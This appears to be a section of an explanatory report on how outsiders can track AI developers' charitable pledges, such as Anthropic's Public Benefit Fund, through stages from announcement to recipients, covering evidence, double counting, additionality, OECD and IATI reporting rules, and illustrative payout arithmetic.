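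Governments have run the largest cash programmes, far larger than any charity's. After the pandemic began in 2020, governments and aid organisations paid more than $800 billion to over 1.5 billion people, according to Aiken and colleagues, and most of that was public money. A donor with a few billion dollars a year can mostly manage without a weak government's help, provided it has permission. To pay out $100 billion a year, it would need identity records, payment agents and a complaints system that reach the whole country, and those take years to build.

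## Tracking a pledge from announcement to recipient

To judge whether a donor has delivered a pledge, an outsider has to find out what stage the money has reached. Headlines usually give the amount announced, which may not reach anyone for years. The table divides the process into six stages and shows where Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund stood in December 2026.

| Stage | What has happened | Best evidence | Anthropic's fund |
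|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The donor has publicly named a sum or a number of shares | A dated statement or a prospectus | Done |
| Legally committed | Someone outside the donor's control owns the gift or can sue for it | A signed contract, a deed of gift or the share register | Not yet, because Anthropic owns the fund |
| Convertible to cash | The holder may sell the shares and can find buyers | Lock-up terms and notices of sale | No sale announced |
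| Paid out | The money has left the donor and any account it advises | Audited accounts of both donor and recipient | No payment announced |
| Spent in low-income countries | An organisation has used the money there | Spending records by country, or a government's budget reports | Nothing to check yet |
| Received by the intended people | Households have the cash or have used the service | Payment records checked against an independent survey | Nothing to check yet |

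These stages can happen in a different order. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic's seven founders sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each in the flotation. They received almost $2 billion in cash before tax, but their pledge is still revocable. If the pledge covers these proceeds, the pledged 80 percent would be about $1.6 billion. The lock-up on their remaining shares is no reason to delay giving this money.

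### What counts as evidence

A prospectus is better evidence than a blog post because American investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus. But a company can truthfully describe a promise that it is free to break. To show that Anthropic's fund is legally committed, an outsider would need to see its operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, and check whether Anthropic can dissolve the fund or take back the shares.

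A notice of sale should give the number of shares and the price. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion, in its notice closing the flotation. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz name only the company and its founders as sellers, so the fund apparently raised no cash for itself. A similar notice from the fund would show that it had money to give.

Anthropic's accounts should eventually show whether the fund has given anything away. In consolidated accounts, shares held by a wholly owned subsidiary count as the company's own, so moving them into the fund creates no expense. When the fund gives shares or cash to an independent charity, Anthropic has to record an expense. A large donation expense would be good evidence that the gift had left the company.

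A payment into a donor-advised fund should not count as paid out, because the donor still recommends where the money goes. The organisations that run these funds publish their total grants but usually not what each donor's account has given. Some transfers are even harder to follow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit they have not named. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell will come from those shares.

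Tax returns help only a little with the later stages. An American charity's return reports foreign spending by region, and a region such as sub-Saharan Africa includes richer countries like South Africa and Botswana. A charity's payment records are also weak evidence that people received the money. In South Kivu, such records could have shown successful payments to accounts that GiveDirectly's staff secretly controlled. Someone independent has to ask a sample of the intended recipients what they received.

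### Credits, investments and double counting

In September 2024, the US State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with eight technology companies, which it said had committed more than $100 million. Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap* lists what the companies offered, including:

- $1 million of access to Claude from Anthropic;
- $10 million of cloud credits from Amazon;
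- $120 million from Google for AI education and training;
- $10 million a year from Nvidia for training;
- up to $45 million of "expertise and technologies" from IBM by the end of 2028;
- more than $10 million from Meta to support open-source AI;
- more than $12 billion from Microsoft for data centres, internet connections and training.

Google's offer alone is larger than $100 million. With one year of Nvidia's spending included, the list adds up to about $12.2 billion, and Microsoft's investment makes up 98 percent of that. Neither total measures how much the companies are giving away.

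Software credits are easy to overvalue. Suppose a developer donates credits with a list price of $1 million. The recipients use 40 percent of them before they expire, and providing that usage costs the developer 30 percent of its list price. The gift then costs the developer about $120,000, or slightly more if some recipients would otherwise have paid. Its value to the recipients could be higher or lower, depending on what they did with the software.

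A developer should therefore report separately the credits people used, the cost of providing them and their list price. It should also report cash separately from credits. Host organisations in the Claude Corps programme, for example, receive both, according to Fortune. American accounting rules already require nonprofits to list gifts in kind separately and explain how they valued them. But nonprofits normally use a market price, so their accounts do not show what the gifts cost the donor.

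Governments have had the same problem with vaccines. For 2021, OECD rules let them count each surplus Covid-19 dose they donated as $6.72 of aid. Critics objected that governments had bought those doses for their own citizens, so giving away the surplus cost them little.

An investment needs a different test, because the investor expects the money back. OECD rules count only the part of a government loan that amounts to a gift:

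gift portion = amount lent − present value of repayments

The OECD discounts repayments on loans to low-income countries at 9 percent a year. If a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1 percent annual interest, with the principal repaid at the end, the repayments are worth about $49 million today, so the government has given about $51 million. A loan at 9 percent interest contains no gift. By this standard, a data centre that a developer builds to earn a commercial return would count as a gift of zero.

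Donors can also count the same money twice. For example, Microsoft's $50 billion pledge of 2026 may include some of the $12 billion it announced in 2024, in which case adding the two would overstate its plans.

Double counting is hard to spot when money passes through several charities. Suppose an Anthropic employee puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund, the fund gives it to GiveWell, and GiveWell gives it to a malaria charity. All four can truthfully report giving or spending $1 million, but only $1 million has reached the malaria programme. A tracker can avoid this by counting only what the last organisation in each chain spends.

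### Whether the money is additional

Even correctly counted money may replace money that would have arrived anyway. For a particular purpose, such as health care:

additional spending = transfer − what the donor would have given anyway − cuts by other donors − cuts by the recipient's government

Suppose a developer pledges $100 million to a country's health ministry, including $20 million it had already planned to give. In response, another donor moves $15 million to a different country, and the government moves $30 million of its own health budget into roads. Health spending is then only $35 million higher than it would have been without the pledge. But the country as a whole is $65 million better off, because the $30 million is still being spent there. Whether that is a failure depends on what the developer promised and how badly the country needed the roads.

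Governments may make such shifts on a large scale. In a 2010 paper in *The Lancet*, Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced its own health spending by 43 cents to $1.14. David Roodman later argued that their method could not show that the aid caused the reduction. Governments under financial strain may receive more aid and cut their budgets at the same time.

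Because the range is so wide, a developer should check what happens to its own gift. It could publish its giving for the three years before the pledge and ask the recipient government for its health budget over the same period. If both stay steady after the gift, displacement is less likely, though still possible, since the government might otherwise have spent more. When a donor cannot reach every district at once, it can run a stronger test by choosing the first districts by lot and comparing total public spending there with spending in the others.

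A contract that forbids a government to cut its own budget could force the finance ministry to keep paying for something the donor now covers. It may be better to require the government to publish any cut so that citizens can judge it.

### Aid-reporting rules and a company-owned fund

Official development assistance must come from a government or one of its agencies, so a gift from an AI developer never counts. The money must go to a country on the OECD's list or to an approved international body, its main aim must be the country's economic development and welfare, and the terms must be more generous than commercial terms. The State Department's contribution to the 2024 partnership, which includes $10 million of foreign assistance, could qualify, but the companies' contributions could not.

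Money can meet the OECD definition of aid without reaching a poor country. The list of eligible recipients includes upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil, and governments may count some of the cost of housing refugees in the donor country during their first year. Those costs made up about 14 percent of all aid in 2022.

The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), which donors and developing countries launched in 2008, is more useful for following a particular grant. Organisations that take part publish their projects in a common format. For each one they give the funder, the organisation doing the work, the dates, the sector and the country or region that is meant to benefit. IATI data also separate three things that press releases often mix together:

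- a commitment is a firm promise to pay;
- a disbursement is a payment to another organisation;
- an expenditure is a payment for goods or services.

Each project has its own identifier. If every organisation in a chain publishes the identifier of the grant it received, an outsider can follow the money and avoid counting it twice. If one of them, such as a donor-advised fund, does not take part, the outsider can no longer trace the money through it. Organisations enter their own data, usually without an independent audit. A project for Malawi may also spend much of its budget on consultants in London.

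The next table shows which reporting duties reach a fund like Anthropic's.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it reach the fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting aid to the OECD | Governments that belong to its aid committee | No, but the fund could report as a private donor |
| Publishing IATI data | Organisations that volunteer, or whose funders require it | Only if Anthropic chooses |
| Filing audited accounts | Listed companies | Yes, as part of Anthropic's accounts, which need not list every grant |
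| Reporting on public benefit at least every two years | Delaware public benefit corporations | Anthropic must report to its stockholders, but can choose its own measures |
| Listing grants in a public tax return | Private foundations | No |

Anthropic's fund could comply with every rule without outsiders being able to find out how much went to low-income countries. Anthropic has also promised that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving in any country, but nobody outside the company can check this without a list of grants.

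Large private donors can practically report their giving voluntarily. The Gates Foundation has reported its grants to the OECD for more than a decade and also publishes IATI data. Anthropic could make such reporting a requirement in its fund's rules and require every organisation it pays to publish data too. Small local groups might need money for the extra work, or could report through a larger partner.

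### A fund with 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion company

The following calculation, like the later one for a windfall payment, is arithmetic based on stated assumptions, not a forecast. Suppose a fund resembles Anthropic's:

- The company is worth $1.5 trillion, so a 5 percent stake is worth $75 billion.
- The fund pays out 5 percent a year, or $3.75 billion.
- It sends a fifth of that, $750 million, to low-income countries.

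Divided among the 767 million people in these countries, that is 98 cents per person per year. It would add about 1.7 percent to the aid they are estimated to receive. If the fund instead gave the money to GiveDirectly, and 87 percent reached recipients, about 593,000 households could get $1,100 each. With five people per household, that would help about 3 million people a year, less than half a percent of the population.

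The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value | Per person | Higher value | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's value | $750 billion | $0.49 | $2 trillion | $1.30 |
| Fund's stake | 4.5% | $0.88 | 7% | $1.37 |
| Yearly payout | 0% | $0 | 10% | $1.96 |
| Share for low-income countries | 0% | $0 | 100% | $4.89 |

The proportion going to low-income countries affects the result most. Anthropic could also choose to pay out nothing, but it cannot keep raising the payout without using up the fund. If the share price stayed flat, a fund that paid out 10 percent of its value each year would at first pay twice as much as one that paid out 5 percent, but by the fourteenth year it would pay less.

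The company's value matters less, though it gets most of the attention. Halving it is a realistic test. *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News story reposted by Ya Libnan, cites a study of 32 of the biggest flotations by the financial firm Truist, which found that more than half of the companies' shares fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. A fund that needed cash after a 50 percent fall would have to sell twice as many shares to make the same payment.

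The percentage also depends on which shares people count. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading at $1.3 trillion based on outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares the company may have to issue later. The fund's 846.8 million shares are about 6.3 percent of the outstanding shares and 4.6 percent of the fully diluted total. A pledge should therefore state the number of shares as well as the percentage.

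The donor's choices, rather than recipients' ability to use the money, limit how much reaches low-income countries. Even the full $3.75 billion would equal only 0.6 percent of those countries' output. Some ministries might struggle to spend their share well, but the fund could send money to households or to vaccination programmes that already work.

### A developer earning 5 percent of world output

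If a developer that had signed a windfall clause earned $5.9 trillion, or 5 percent of gross world product, it would owe about $955 billion under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates. That is more than the $643 billion that low-income countries produce in a year. If the distributor sent these countries a fifth of the money, as the fund did, they would get $191 billion, or about $249 per person, roughly 250 times as much as they got from the fund.

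| Assumption changed | Total owed | A fifth of it, as a share of low-income countries' output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $955 billion | 30% |
| Profit is 1% of gross world product | $10.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Profit is 2.5% of gross world product | $365 billion | 11% |
| Profit is 10% of gross world product | $2.13 trillion | 66% |
| Five independent firms earn 1% each | $53 billion | 1.7% |
| World output doubles, but the developer's profit and low-income countries' output do not | $729 billion | 23% |

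This result depends most on the developer's profit as a share of world output. If profit falls from 5 to 1 percent of output, the payment shrinks by a factor of 90, because almost none of the profit is left in the 20 percent bracket. The result also depends heavily on how the distributor divides the money. Sending everything to low-income countries would multiply their share by five, while an equal payment to everyone in the world would give those countries about 9 percent of the total, or $89 billion.

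These comparisons use today's economies. If one company earned $5.9 trillion, total world output would probably be much larger, and low-income countries might have grown too, or lost export industries to automation. The calculation also assumes that the developer pays in full.

If the money arrives, the recipients' capacity may limit how much they can use each year. Low-income countries receive aid worth about 7 percent of their output. Some studies find that more aid stops raising growth once it reaches about 15 percent of output, while others put the point above 40 percent. These countries could absorb another $51 billion a year at 15 percent, just over 5 percent of the windfall payment, or another $212 billion at 40 percent, about 22 percent of it.

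A fifth of the windfall payment would therefore be nearly four times the $51 billion that low-income countries could absorb in a year under the cautious estimate, but just within the limit under the generous one. The whole payment would far exceed both limits. If the $75 billion fund sent these countries its entire yearly payout, it would use only about 7 percent of the cautious limit.
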